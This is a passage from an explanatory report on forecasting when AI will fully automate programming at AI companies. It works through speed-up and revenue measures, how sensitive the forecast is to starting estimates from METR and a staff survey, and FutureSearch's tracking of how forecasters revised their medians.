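- **Research speed-up.** This is how much faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The forecasters prefer this measure because it is clearer what level would correspond to full automation.
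- **Revenue.** The forecasters relate AI companies' income to the abilities of their models, then guess what income a company would have when it could automate programming.

The calculation for research speed-up uses Kokotajlo's central guesses from mid-2026, which were that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that full automation corresponded to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so full automation would arrive in spring 2028.

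The forecast's main weakness is its starting speed-up. METR's experiments suggested only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With the other guesses unchanged, a starting speed-up of 1.04 moves the date to early 2030, and one of 4 moves it to the summer of 2027. So the forecast is far from precise, but a range of less than three years is small compared with the decades between the different biological anchors.

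New observations from outside neuroscience also change these forecasts quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that contributed to the original scenario's timelines, tracks predictions of when AI will match the best programmers at AI companies in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). During 2025, Kokotajlo's median moved back to 2029 and Lifland's to about 2032. In April 2026, both moved their dates about a year and a half earlier, because the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and because they were impressed by AI programming tools they had used. FutureSearch moved its own forecast from 2032 to 2031.

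AI could automate programming without matching everything a human brain does. There may be no reliable trend to extend for abilities that AI systems have barely begun to acquire, such as learning a new manual trade as quickly as an apprentice. A forecaster who has to use brain estimates for these abilities should apply the delays in the table only to them, and still base the date for automated research on evidence from AI systems. If AI then speeds up research into chips and algorithms, *g* will rise and the remaining delay will shrink.
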